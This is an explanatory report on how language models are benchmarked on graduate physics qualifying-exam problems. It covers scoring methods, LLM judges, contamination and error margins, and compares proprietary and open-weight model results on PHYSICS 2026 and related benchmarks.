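# Language models and human experts on graduate-level physics problems

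## Graduate physics problems and how models are scored on them

A large language model is a computer program that has learned the patterns of a very large body of text and writes text in reply to a prompt. Researchers measure what these models can do with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems with agreed answers. Physics has become a common source of benchmark problems, partly because solving them requires recognising which laws apply, putting them into equations and doing the mathematics correctly. The answer is also usually a number or formula that someone else can check. Universities already set doctoral-level problems for people, so a rough standard exists before any model attempts them.

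### The PhD qualifying exam

A qualifying exam is a test that physics departments give to doctoral students, usually in the first two years. Traditionally, students had to pass it before moving on to research. According to George Mason University's *Qualifying Exams for Doctor of Philosophy in Physics*, its exams are meant to ensure that candidates meet a minimum standard of knowledge and have the independent analytical skill that thesis research needs.

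Graduate physics exams vary in format. MIT's exam has four 75-minute sections, and students answer one of two questions in each, according to its *Doctoral Student Handbook* (2026). The department sets no pass mark in advance. UC Santa Cruz requires five closed-book papers of three hours each (*Qualifying Examinations*). Students answer two of three questions and need 12 out of 20 points. *PHYSICS* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025; revised 2026, hereafter PHYSICS 2026), a benchmark of qualifying-exam problems, reports that pass marks generally lie between 40% and 70%.

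The term "graduate-level" describes the students who take physics qualifying exams better than it describes the material. Montana State University, in *The Physics Graduate Qualifying Exam* (2025), says its problems are at the level of an upper-division undergraduate course. UC Santa Cruz recommends an undergraduate textbook for mechanics and a much harder graduate one, Jackson's *Classical Electrodynamics*, for electromagnetism. Much of the difficulty comes from having to find the right method without hints, on any topic in physics, in limited time.

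Four subjects appear almost everywhere. In classical mechanics, students derive how bodies move, often from energy functions (the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian) instead of forces. A typical task is to find the frequencies at which a bar hung from a string will swing. In electromagnetism, they calculate the fields that charges and currents produce, in empty space and inside materials, and the waves that accelerating charges give off. In quantum mechanics, they find the energy levels of particles and the probabilities of measurement results, and use approximations for systems that nobody can solve exactly. In statistical physics, they derive bulk properties such as pressure, and changes of phase such as boiling, from the possible states of very many particles.

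PHYSICS 2026 also has separate categories for optics, which covers lenses, interference and diffraction, and atomic physics, which covers the energy levels of atoms and the light they emit. Departments often include these topics in their other exam papers. MIT puts diffraction and polarization under electromagnetism, and the fine structure of hydrogen under quantum mechanics. Another physics department dropped optics and atomic physics from its exam in 2018 because it considered them specialised, according to its page for first-year students.

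### A worked problem

One electromagnetism problem in PHYSICS 2026 concerns a spherical capacitor, which stores charge on two concentric metal spheres. The inner sphere has radius a and charge Q, and the outer sphere has radius b and charge −Q. A dielectric (an insulating material) with permittivity ε₁ fills one half of the gap between them, and another with permittivity ε₂ fills the other half. Permittivity is the ratio of the electric displacement D to the electric field E. The student must find (a) the displacement in each half, (b) the electric field in each half and (c) the capacitance, which is the charge divided by the voltage between the spheres.

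The solution begins with a boundary condition. Where two dielectrics meet, the part of E that runs along the surface between them must be the same on both sides. Here that surface is flat and passes through the centre, so a field pointing straight outwards runs along it. At any distance r from the centre, E therefore has the same strength in both halves:

E = A/r², where A is a constant still to find.

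Gauss's law supplies the constant. It equates the total flux of D out of a closed surface with the free charge inside. For a sphere of radius r drawn between the plates, an area of 2πr² lies in each dielectric, with D = ε₁A/r² on one side and D = ε₂A/r² on the other. Adding the two contributions gives

2π(ε₁ + ε₂)A = Q, so A = Q / (2π(ε₁ + ε₂)).

Parts (a) and (b) follow at once:

E = Q / (2π(ε₁ + ε₂)r²) in both halves,

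D₁ = ε₁Q / (2π(ε₁ + ε₂)r²) and D₂ = ε₂Q / (2π(ε₁ + ε₂)r²).

For part (c), integrating E from a to b gives the voltage V = A(b − a)/(ab), and dividing Q by it gives

C = 2π(ε₁ + ε₂)ab / (b − a).

A careful student would now check the formula by setting ε₁ and ε₂ equal, which gives the textbook result for an ordinary spherical capacitor, 4πεab/(b − a). The problem uses standard material. Stony Brook University's *List of Comprehensive Exams Topics* includes Gauss's law, capacitance, and dielectrics with their boundary conditions.

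Zhao and colleagues count four answers in this problem: D₁, D₂, E and C. Suppose a solver mistakenly uses the area of the whole sphere, 4πr², for each half. The constant A is then half its correct value, so D₁, D₂ and E are also halved and C is doubled. This one mistake in the second step makes all four answers wrong, while a similar mistake in the final integral would affect only C.

At Montana State, two faculty members grade each exam problem independently and then reconcile their marks. They aim to reward the understanding a student shows, so they deduct little for unimportant mistakes and give no partial credit for an answer without any work. Benchmarks usually score only the final answer, so a small mistake that changes it would lose more credit than in a real exam.

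### From answers to scores

Such scoring needs closed-ended problems, which have a definite final answer that somebody can check. The reference answer is the one the benchmark's makers supply as correct. When a problem has several reference answers, the makers must decide how to score a solver who gets only some of them.

Strict accuracy is the share of problems in which every answer is correct. Partial credit is the fraction of correct answers within each problem, averaged over problems. A solver who gets D₁, D₂ and E right and the capacitance wrong earns 0 under strict accuracy and 0.75 under partial credit. If the solver also gets a second, single-answer problem right, strict accuracy over the two problems is 50% and partial credit is 87.5%. Zhao and colleagues also report answer-level accuracy, the share of correct answers across all problems, which in this example is four out of five,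 or 80%.

Strict accuracy penalizes problems with many parts the most. If a solver had a 90% chance of getting each answer right and errors were independent, it would get all of a four-answer problem right only about 66% of the time. Errors in physics tend to occur together, as the capacitor example shows, so the true figure would be between 66% and 90%. Two subfields with equally hard physics can therefore have different strict scores because one has more answers per problem.

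Language models' output is partly random, so researchers often run each problem several times. Mean@k is the average accuracy over k attempts, and pass@k is the share of problems that the model solves at least once in k attempts. For example, if a model attempts two problems four times each, and solves the first every time and the second only once, its mean@4 is 62.5% and its pass@4 is 100%. Mean@4 is the better guide to what a user gets by asking once, since pass@4 is useful only to someone who can tell which of the four answers is right.

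### Graders and recorded failures

A rule-based grader is a program that uses fixed rules, for example computer algebra, to decide whether a model's answer matches the reference answer. It is inexpensive to run and consistent, but it can mark a correct answer wrong over a trivial difference in form. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, give an example from PHYBench, a benchmark whose grader measures how far one expression differs from another. The problem was to find the tension in a rope tied round three balls, with a fourth ball of the same weight P resting on top. The reference answer was √6P/18 and the model's answer was P/(3√6). The two are equal, but the grader gave the model zero.

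The alternative is an LLM judge, a language model that decides whether an answer matches the reference. In PHYSICS 2026 the judge receives the question, the model's final response and the reference answers, and returns a verdict on each answer. It does not solve the problem itself. Zhao and colleagues gave it written rules:

- A formula must be algebraically equivalent to the reference; a missing factor or a wrong sign makes it incorrect.
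- A number must lie within 1% of the reference or agree with it after rounding to the same number of significant figures.
- A response that hedges between two answers is incorrect, even if one of them is right.

This kind of LLM judge can easily grade the rope problem, but earlier research that Zhao and colleagues cite found that LLM judges tend to accept wrong answers from stronger models.

A failure on a benchmark is not always the model's fault. Ansari and colleagues sort failures into three categories. In a model error, the problem and the reference answer are sound and the model's answer is wrong, as with the misplaced 4πr² above. In a grader error, the model is right and the grader marks it wrong, as with the rope. In a benchmark error, the question or its reference answer is flawed. One problem in their audit required the flight time of an electron but gave no distance or timing data.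 The model replied that the answer could not be determined, while the reference answer was 33 nanoseconds. Another problem had −√2 as the reference answer for a ratio that by definition cannot be negative.

### Models and their settings

Papers on physics problems often distinguish models in two ways. The first is by access. A proprietary model, such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, is available only through its developer's service, while anyone can download and run the trained parameters of an open-weight model, such as Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B. Many papers call open-weight models "open-source". The second is by whether the developer has trained the model to write a long chain of working before it answers. Models trained this way are called thinking models, and they can be proprietary or open-weight.

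A model's score depends on the settings it is tested with. Models write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and testers cap how many a model may produce. Zhao and colleagues allow thinking models 65,536 tokens and other models 8,192. A model that reaches the cap before writing any answer scores zero on the whole problem. Some developers also offer a reasoning-effort setting that controls how much the model reasons. Ansari and colleagues used the "High" setting for almost all their tests, but raised two of their three main models to "Max" on one especially hard benchmark.

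On the benchmarks with problems written specially by physicists, Ansari and colleagues ran GPT-5.6-Sol and Claude Fable 5 inside coding programs with tools enabled, but ran Gemini 3.1 Pro without tools. A gap between Gemini and the other two on those problems could therefore reflect access to tools as well as ability in physics.

### Contamination and human baselines

Contamination is the presence of test problems or their solutions in a model's training data. A contaminated model may recall an answer it could not have derived. Qualifying-exam problems clearly carry this risk, because departments and publishers have been publishing them for decades. MIT posts past papers with full solutions. World Scientific's *Problems and Solutions on Optics* draws on twenty years of graduate exam questions from seven American universities, including Princeton and Berkeley. The capacitor problem still refers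 to "Fig. 1.29", presumably a figure in the book it came from. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that they have not measured the overlap between their problems and any model's training data.

A model may have memorized the solutions to old problems word for word. Students also practice on past exams, so they have some familiarity with the questions, but a student who has worked through a hundred old problems has mostly learned methods. Newly written problems reduce the risk of memorization, but physicists have to write and check them.

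Comparing models with people requires a human baseline, which is the score of a stated group of people on the same problems under stated conditions. Exam pass marks are a poor substitute. Students at MIT and UC Santa Cruz choose among questions, and Montana State discards the lowest of each student's three marks. A student at UC Santa Cruz can pass with 6 out of 10 points on each of two questions, but would score 0% by strict accuracy if neither answer was completely right.

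### The sampling error of a score

Any benchmark is a sample of the problems that its makers might have chosen, and a different sample would have given a somewhat different score. If a model gets a proportion p of n problems right, the standard error of its score, which is the typical size of this chance variation, is

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n).

About 95% of the time, a model's score falls within 1.96 standard errors of the score it would get on an unlimited supply of similar problems. The main comparison in PHYSICS 2026 uses 602 problems, so a score of 90% has a standard error of 1.2 points and a 95% margin of about 2.4 points either way. With 50 problems, the size of one condensed-matter benchmark that Ansari and colleagues audited, the margin at 90% is 8.3 points, and a model at 90% is hard to tell from one at 84%.

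The formula treats each problem as a separate draw, so each problem has to count as one observation. Counting the capacitor problem's four answers as four independent observations would make the score look more certain than it is. Zhao and colleagues use a bootstrap that resamples whole problems. They repeatedly draw problems at random from their set, recompute the score each time, and report the range that holds 95% of the results.

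Published margins of error may still be too narrow. Messing (2026), cited in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), found that typical evaluation pipelines understate standard errors by 40 to 60%. Correcting for that would widen a margin of 2.4 points to between 4 and 6. Standard errors also don't account for a lenient judge or a wrong reference answer, which shift the score without changing the margin.

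If two models each score about 90% on 602 problems, treating their scores as independent gives a margin of error of about 3.4 points on the difference between them. But the models faced the same problems and will tend to fail on the same hard ones, so Miller, in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), recommends analyzing the difference on each problem. If the two models' results had a correlation of 0.5, the margin would fall to 2.4 points. Wang, in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025), found that such paired comparisons can detect differences several times smaller than unpaired comparisons can.

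## PhD qualifying exam problems: proprietary and open-weight models compared

Zhao and colleagues tested four proprietary and 49 open-weight models on PHYSICS 2026. The best proprietary model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, solved 90.4% of the test problems without figures. The best open-weight model, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, solved 88.5%. The test is too small to confirm this gap, but the gap is much wider on problems with figures. Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2025) reported a best score of 59.9% on the 2025 version of the benchmark. The 90.4% score depends on choices about which problems to keep and who grades the answers.

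### Building the problem set

The problems come from textbooks and public online sources. Seven second- and third-year undergraduates in physics or related degrees transcribed them and wrote step-by-step solutions. Each had passed a qualification test, and a second annotator checked every problem. The 2025 version contains 1,297 problems.

The 2026 version of PHYSICS covers only the part of a qualifying exam that ends in a number, a formula or a short statement that a grader can check. It leaves out requests for proofs, explanations and drawings, which made up 752 of the 3,482 subquestions, or about a fifth. This and related checks removed 188 whole problems, including 93 with nothing gradable left and 79 that had lost a definition the rest of the problem needed.

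Agents built on Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra then checked the reference answers. One agent solved each problem without seeing the reference. A second agent compared that attempt with the reference and corrected any error that an independent derivation confirmed. A third, with no memory of the earlier steps, reviewed the result. The original answer was kept if the disagreement was only about interpretation, convention or approximation.

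This process changed a reference answer in 245 of the 1,034 problems the team eventually released, nearly a quarter. Some errors were tiny. In one problem about a coaxial capacitor, the reference answer for the maximum voltage was 9.2 × 10³ V, but the correct value is 9.1 × 10³ V. The 1.1% difference is just outside the 1% tolerance, so a model with the right number would have failed the whole problem.

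The released set has 2,559 answers, or 2.47 per problem. About 60% are formulas, 31% are numbers and the rest are short statements. The set is split into 240 problems for developers to practise on and 794 for testing. The main ranking uses the 602 test problems without figures because text-only models can attempt them too. Models are not told how many answers a problem requires, so they have to work out from the question which quantities to give.

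### Scores on problems without figures

The table gives strict accuracy, in percent, for the eight highest-scoring models. The number of problems in each subfield is in brackets.

| Model | Access | Atomic (101) | Electro-magnetism (119) | Classical mechanics (83) | Optics (51) | Quantum mechanics (127) | Statistical physics (121) | All (602) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | proprietary | 94.1 | 92.4 | 89.2 | 80.4 | 91.3 | 89.3 | 90.4 |
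| GPT-6 Sol | proprietary | 93.1 | 92.4 | 89.2 | 86.3 | 88.2 | 89.3 | 90.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | proprietary | 90.1 | 93.3 | 89.2 | 84.3 | 90.6 | 88.4 | 89.9 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | open-weight | 87.1 | 86.6 | 91.6 | 86.3 | 88.2 | 90.9 | 88.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | open-weight | 86.1 | 87.4 | 91.6 | 86.3 | 87.4 | 90.1 | 88.2 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | open-weight | 85.1 | 85.7 | 90.4 | 82.4 | 85.0 | 84.3 | 85.5 |
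| GPT-6 Luna | proprietary | 83.2 | 85.7 | 85.5 | 78.4 | 83.5 | 78.5 | 82.7 |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | open-weight | 81.2 | 83.2 | 84.3 | 74.5 | 78.0 | 81.8 | 80.9 |

GPT-6 Astra solved 544 problems and Qwen3.8-27B solved 533, a lead of 1.8 points with a 95% interval from −0.8 to 4.8. Although the interval includes zero, it does not show that the models are equally good. It is also consistent with a lead of almost five points for GPT-6 Astra or a lead of less than one point for Qwen3.8-27B.

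The ranking changed on the 184 practice problems without figures. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 91.8% on these, ahead of GPT-6 Sol at 90.2% and Qwen3.8-27B at 87.5%, although Qwen3.8-27B had scored higher than DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the test set.

All four proprietary models come from OpenAI, so the comparison is between one company's models and other developers' open-weight models. The two groups' scores overlap, since GPT-6 Luna, the weakest proprietary model, scored below three open-weight models.

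Partial credit changes little among the top models. With it, GPT-6 Astra scores 94.6%, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash 93.4% and Qwen3.8-27B 92.6%. GPT-6 Astra failed 9.6% of the problems under strict accuracy but lost only 5.4% of the partial credit, so it still got about 44% of the answers right on the problems it failed.

Scores fall quickly below the leaders, and 41 of the 49 open-weight models solved fewer than half the problems. This is mostly because of which models the team chose to run. Many of the 41 are small or several generations old, such as ChatGLM3-6B (2.0%) and Mistral-7B (4.3%). The test did not include the largest recent open-weight models, such as Moonshot's Kimi K3 and the 2.4-trillion-parameter version of Qwen3.8. The top of the list is more relevant to someone choosing an open-weight model today, and a model there with 27 billion parameters comes within two points of OpenAI's best.

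### Thinking models, size and successive generations

The 17 highest-ranked models are all thinking models. The 21 thinking models in the test averaged 59.6%, and the other 32 averaged 14.8%. No model without thinking scored above 32.4%.

Some of that 45-point gap comes from other differences between the groups. The four OpenAI models are all thinking models, and without them the average for thinking models falls to about 53%. Thinking models also tend to be newer. Closer comparisons, between related models, give mixed results. An older 32-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek trained on the outputs of its own thinking model, DeepSeek-R1, scored 42.2%, against 19.4% for the ordinary Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. But Mistral's Ministral 3 8B scored 20.8% in its reasoning version and 31.6% in its ordinary one. Microsoft's Phi-4 scored 28.6%, and a later reasoning model in the same family, which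 also handles images, scored 15.8%.

Among the ten lowest-scoring thinking models, only 37 of 3,977 failures had reached the token limit, so running out of tokens explains almost none of their poor performance. Zhao and colleagues also sorted each thinking model's completed responses by length and found that the shortest third were right 73.9% of the time and the longest third 45.7%. The most likely reason is that harder problems need more working, so this does not mean that shorter answers would be better.

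Scores rose unevenly with model size. Alibaba's Qwen3.5 family gained 60 points between its 2-billion and 122-billion-parameter models, 54 of them by 9 billion. Google's Gemma 4 family gained most of its 54.5 points in its last step, to 31 billion. In the older Qwen2.5 family, going from 14 to 32 billion parameters made no measurable difference (0.5 points, with an interval from −2.3 to 3.3).

Gains between successive generations also vary widely, from under 5 points to almost 70 in these examples:

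| Earlier model | Score | Later model | Score | Gain (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 19.4 | Qwen3.8-27B | 88.5 | 69.1 (65.4 to 72.8) |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 18.9 | Qwen3.5-9B | 75.1 | 56.1 (51.8 to 60.5) |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 21.4 | Mistral-Small-4-119B | 63.8 | 42.4 (37.9 to 46.7) |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 61.5 | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 88.2 | 26.7 (23.1 to 30.6) |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 25.9 | Llama-4-Scout | 30.6 | 4.7 (1.3 to 8.1) |

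Qwen3.8-27B is slightly smaller than the model it replaced and solves more than four times as many problems. This gain can't be attributed to a single cause, because the later model also reasons before answering and the earlier one does not. The earlier and later models in each pair often differ in size and in whether they handle images too. The problems are also public and more likely to have appeared in a later model's training data, so memorization could explain part of each gain.

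### Which subfields are hardest

Averaged over all 53 models, strict accuracy is lowest in quantum mechanics (25.7%), followed by electromagnetism (30.9%) and classical mechanics (31.0%). Much of the difference arises because strict accuracy penalizes problems with many parts. Quantum mechanics problems require 2.91 answers on average, and no other subfield averages more than 2.41.

Scoring each answer separately removes this effect and changes the order. Quantum mechanics rises to 43.6%, above classical mechanics at 39.3% and electromagnetism at 38.8%. The average also mainly reflects the weak models. Among the ten strongest, classical mechanics is highest at 86.3%, followed by quantum mechanics at 84.0%, and optics is lowest at 80.4%. Optics has only 51 test problems without figures, so each one is worth about two percentage points. GPT-6 Astra's 80.4% in optics and Qwen3.8-27B's 86.3%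 differ by three problems.

GPT-6 Astra solved 11 more problems than Qwen3.8-27B overall. It solved seven more in atomic physics, seven more in electromagnetism and four more in quantum mechanics. Qwen3.8-27B solved three more in optics and two more in each of the other two subfields, classical mechanics and statistical physics.

The lead is 6.9 points in atomic physics, with an interval from 1.0 to 13.3, and 5.9 points in electromagnetism, with an interval starting at 0.0. These results are weak on their own, because even if two models were equally good in all six subfields, and the subfields were independent, at least one of the six intervals would exclude zero about a quarter of the time.

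The other OpenAI models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Sol, also beat every open-weight model in both atomic physics and electromagnetism. This gives the pattern some support, but less than two independent confirmations would, because models from the same developer probably share strengths and weaknesses. OpenAI's lead in these two subfields is probably real, but the data aren't enough to determine its size.

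### Problems with figures

The test set also has 192 problems with figures, such as circuit diagrams or drawings of apparatus, which only multimodal models (those that accept images) can attempt. All 22 open-weight multimodal models scored lower on these problems than on those without figures, by 7.3 points on average. Among the seven that scored at least 60% on problems without figures, the average drop was 4.1 points. The mix of subfields does not explain the drop, which was 8.2 points after the team adjusted for it.

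The four OpenAI models scored 1.7 points higher on problems with figures than on problems without them. The physics in the figure problems is therefore not harder, at least for these models, and the open-weight models' losses probably come from reading the images. In an analysis of Qwen3.5-9B's wrong answers, misread figures accounted for about a fifth, which supports this explanation.

Open-weight models have nearly caught up with proprietary ones on problems stated entirely in words, but they are still clearly behind on problems with figures. The published totals for all 794 test problems imply that GPT-6 Astra solved 179 of the 192 problems with figures, or 93%. Qwen3.8-27B solved 159, or 83%, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash solved 160. The 10-point gap between GPT-6 Astra and Qwen3.8-27B is larger than the margin of error, which is about 6 points if the two scores are treated as independent.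 Over the whole test set, GPT-6 Astra scored 91.1% and Qwen3.8-27B scored 87.2%.

### The judge is one of the contestants

GLM-5.3-Flash, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, graded every response, including its own. It ranked sixth with 85.5%. Zhao and colleagues tested its grading in several ways.

GLM-5.3-Flash was first tested as a grader on artificial responses whose correct verdicts were known in advance. Some were unchanged reference answers, and some were reference answers shifted by 0.5%, which is still within tolerance. The rest were made wrong by doubling a value, hedging between two answers, leaving an answer out, or swapping the answers to two parts. The model gave the expected verdict on 202 of 204 altered or control answers, and in both misses it accepted a hedged answer. This is an easy test because real mistakes are seldom as obvious as a doubled number.

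A harder check compared two judges, GLM-5.3-Flash and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, on real responses. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash was also one of the models being compared. The judges graded 476 answers that Qwen3.5-9B had given to 200 randomly chosen problems, and they agreed on 93.5% of them. GLM-5.3-Flash was more lenient in 29 of the 31 disagreements. Four human reviewers examined these disagreements without knowing which judge had given which verdict. They agreed with GLM-5.3-Flash in 27 cases and with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash in 4.

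The team also had DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash grade GLM-5.3-Flash's responses to the 602 problems. The score was 80.6%, 5.0 points lower than when GLM-5.3-Flash graded itself. The earlier check suggests that the gap reflects DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's stricter grading, but GLM-5.3-Flash could also favour its own answers. In that check, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash rejected about 6% more of Qwen3.5-9B's answers than GLM-5.3-Flash did, and the human reviewers mostly thought this extra strictness was wrong. GLM-5.3-Flash's real score is probably nearer 85% than 80%, although nobody adjudicated the disagreements about its answers.

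The judge's behaviour with the strongest models remains untested. Both checks on real responses used answers from Qwen3.5-9B and GLM-5.3-Flash, and neither used answers from OpenAI's models, where the tendency of LLM judges to be lenient with stronger models would matter most. A difference of a point or two in leniency could erase or double a 1.8-point gap, but it would matter much less for the 45-point gap between thinking models and the rest.

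### Who checked the answers, and which problems were removed

GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra helped to check the reference answers, and both then ranked at the top. If GPT-6 Astra made a mistake as a checker and a second agent confirmed it, the benchmark would contain a wrong reference answer that GPT-6 Astra is likely to match. Requiring a separate verifier to confirm each correction reduces this risk, but models trained in similar ways can make the same mistakes. If one in twenty of the 245 corrected problems were wrong in this way, it would add about one point to GPT-6 Astra's score.

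The open-weight leader also got some help from corrections to the reference answers. The team found 168 problems on which Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3.8-27B gave the same answer and were both marked wrong, and re-derived the answers to 157 of them. This turned up eight possible errors in the references, and a second verifier confirmed six. The team corrected five references and removed the sixth problem. The five corrected problems are worth at most 0.8 points on the main test. Most of the 168 shared answers turned out to be wrong, which is also a reason to be cautious about relying on agreement between related models.

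The removal of defective problems had a larger effect. After running the models, Zhao and colleagues reviewed the answers that all five leading models had missed, and removed 75 problems with confirmed defects:

- 27 had an incorrect reference answer.
- 27 had an ambiguous question or answer.
- 11 could not be graded reliably, for example because the question left an approximation unstated.
- 9 had some other defect in the question.
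- 1 had a labelling or format problem.

Every one of these had counted as a failure for all five leading models, so removing them raised those models' scores. The size of the increase can be estimated. The 75 problems came from the whole set of 1,109 that remained at that stage, including practice problems and problems with figures. If they were spread evenly, about 44 belonged to the main test, since 602 of the 1,034 released problems do. Putting them back as failures gives

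544 / (602 + 44) = 84.2%

for GPT-6 Astra instead of 90.4%. In the extreme case where all 75 belonged to the main test, the score would be 80.4%.

Counting these problems as failures is too harsh, because a model may be right when the reference is wrong, and an ambiguous question has no single right answer. But the review could only raise the leading models' scores, since it looked at problems that all of them had missed. It would not find problems where a model's wrong answer matched a wrong reference, which can happen when the model has memorised an incorrect published solution. The 90.4% figure is therefore probably slightly too high, and 84% is better treated as a low estimate than as a corrected score.

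The comparison between models hardly changes. If Qwen3.8-27B also missed all 44, its score would fall to about 82.5%, and GPT-6 Astra would still be 11 problems ahead.

### Claude and Gemini on other graduate problem sets

No Claude or Gemini model took the test, though Claude Opus 5 helped check the references. The only Google models in the ranking are the open-weight Gemma models, the best of which scored 77.4%.

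The most useful benchmark is QFT-Bench, from *LLMs Can Tackle High Energy Theoretical Physics, yet Gaps Remain* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026). It has 75 problems in quantum field theory, which physicists use to describe elementary particles and the forces between them. They range from hard graduate coursework to early research, so they are more advanced than a qualifying exam. Some are new, and the rest are substantial rewrites of textbook and lecture material. Each has a single formula as its answer. The team tested draft problems on Claude Sonnet 5 and used its responses to find and fix ambiguous wording.

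The evaluation covered 39 models, 22 proprietary and 17 open-weight. A computer-algebra program graded each answer first. When it could not confirm that an answer matched the reference answer, Claude Opus 5 graded it using the reference answer and a worked solution. The table gives selected results in percent.

| Model | Access | Computer algebra alone | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1-Sol | proprietary | 68.0 | 100.0 |
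| Claude Opus 5.5 | proprietary | 72.0 | 98.7 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | proprietary | 85.3 | 98.7 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 (Meta) | proprietary | 81.3 | 98.7 |
| Qwen3.8, 2.4 trillion parameters | open-weight | 66.7 | 96.0 |
| Kimi K3 | open-weight | 64.0 | 94.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | open-weight | 64.0 | 92.0 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | open-weight | 53.3 | 80.0 |

Each of the 75 problems is worth 1.3 points, so the four proprietary models are effectively tied. Even a perfect score is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 4%. The set is now too easy to separate the leading developers. Scores also depend heavily on the judge, which accounts for about 27 of Claude Opus 5.5's 98.7 points. The Claude judge gave full marks to GPT-6.1-Sol, despite a possible bias towards Claude models.

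DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8-27B are almost tied on the qualifying-exam problems, but on the more specialised problems DeepSeek's model solved 69 of 75 and Qwen's solved 60. Although this gap of 12 percentage points is only just larger than the margin of error of about 11, it suggests that a small open-weight model can match the leaders on exam problems and fall behind on more specialised material. The largest open-weight models are much closer to the proprietary ones.

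GPT-5.6 Sol scored 98.7% on QFT-Bench and 89.9% on PHYSICS 2026, although QFT-Bench is the harder test. The gap is more likely to come from QFT-Bench having only one answer per problem, and from Liu and colleagues' work to remove ambiguity, than from newness, which should make problems harder to recall. If so, some of the remaining failures on PHYSICS 2026 have little to do with physics.

Other 2026 studies that include Claude or Gemini are smaller or use older models. Ansari and colleagues tested Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6-Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro without tools on three sets of public exercises and exam problems. After expert corrections, all nine scores were between 84.8% and 94.6%. *Evaluating Large Language Models on Quantum Mechanics* (Rithvik, 2026) gave 20 tasks to 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Alibaba and DeepSeek. Flagship models averaged 81%, mid-tier models 77% and fast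 models 67%. These averages pool all five developers, so they are of little use for judging any one company.

In *Using Large Language Models in Physics Education* (2026), Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, from December 2024, scored 98.2% on quantum mechanics but 75.8% on electromagnetism (standard error 11.8 points). Scores on classical mechanics reached the ceiling only with the next generation of models. These results don't show that Claude or Gemini is clearly better or worse than OpenAI's models on graduate problems.

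### Two benchmarks called PHYSICS

Scores from an unrelated dataset are easy to mistake for those on the 2025 qualifying-exam benchmark. *Scaling Physical Reasoning with the PHYSICS Dataset* (Zheng, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) presents 8,284 problems from more than 100 textbooks, translated between English and Chinese to make 16,568 in all. The problems range from high school to graduate level and cover five subjects, one fewer than the qualifying-exam benchmark. Most are for training models, and 2,000 are for testing. The top score in that paper was 58.9%, by OpenAI's o3, close to the 59.9% that o3-mini scored on the qualifying-exam benchmark.

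*Training Specialist Models without Reasoning Trajectories for Domain Expert Distillation* (Tu, Li and colleagues, 2026) confuses the qualifying-exam dataset with the textbook dataset. It cites the qualifying-exam paper as the source of its physics test, but describes a bilingual dataset with five subjects and 2,000 test problems, which matches the textbook dataset. It reports 90.2% for Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model from 2025. If that were a qualifying-exam score, Qwen3-8B would be level with GPT-6 Astra. A thinking model that DeepSeek built from Qwen3-8B scored 45.8% on PHYSICS 2026.

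The 2026 version of the qualifying-exam benchmark replaced the 2025 paper at the same web address and under the same title, so a citation written for the 2025 scores now leads to the 2026 ones. The number of problems is the quickest way to tell which benchmark a score belongs to. PHYSICS 2025 has 1,297 problems, PHYSICS 2026 has 1,034, and the textbook dataset has 8,284 or 16,568.

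## One exam benchmark measured in 2025 and again in 2026

The 2026 version of PHYSICS retested all 28 open-weight models from the 2025 version. A released open-weight model's parameters stay the same, so any change in its score must come from the test or from how the team ran it. Some changes were very large. DeepSeek-R1, the best open-weight model in the 2025 test, went from 44.3% to 74.1%, and a smaller model trained on its outputs went from 6.8% to 57.6%.

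### The 2025 results

In 2025 Zhao and colleagues tested five proprietary and 28 open-weight models on 1,000 problems. Text-only models received only the problems without figures. OpenAI's o3-mini scored highest with 59.9%, below the 70% to 80% that the team reported for human experts. The other proprietary models were o1-mini (43.6%), Gemini 1.5 Pro (38.4%), GPT-4o (36.7%) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (34.7%). DeepSeek-R1 led the open-weight models, followed by Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math-72B with 32.2%, and 20 of the 28 scored below 20%.

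The team concluded that there was a "substantial disparity" between open-weight and proprietary models. They cited DeepSeek-R1's 44.3% as evidence that long reasoning was not enough to raise scores much.

Proprietary models led only because of o3-mini. Without it, DeepSeek-R1 would have ranked first, narrowly ahead of o1-mini. The benchmark's workshop abstract, also by Zhao and colleagues, listed DeepSeek-R1 as the best model, at 45.4%.

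### The same models on the 2026 version

The table compares the 2025 and 2026 partial-credit scores, in percent, for seven of the models. It uses partial credit because the 2025 score was partial credit, while the main 2026 ranking uses strict accuracy. DeepSeek-R1's strict accuracy in 2026 was 61.5%, and comparing that with its 2025 score would understate the change by 12.6 points.

| Model | Thinking model | 2025 | 2026 | Gain |
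|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | yes | 44.3 | 74.1 | 29.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | yes | 6.8 | 57.6 | 50.8 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | yes | 12.1 | 50.2 | 38.1 |
| Phi-4 | no | 29.1 | 43.4 | 14.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B | no | 32.2 | 43.3 | 11.1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | no | 31.5 | 40.3 | 8.8 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | no | 28.7 | 38.6 | 9.9 |

On average, the three thinking models gained 39.6 points and the other 25 gained 7.8. As a result, the distilled DeepSeek model rose from 21st to second among the 28 open-weight models, and QwQ-32B-Preview rose from 15th to third.

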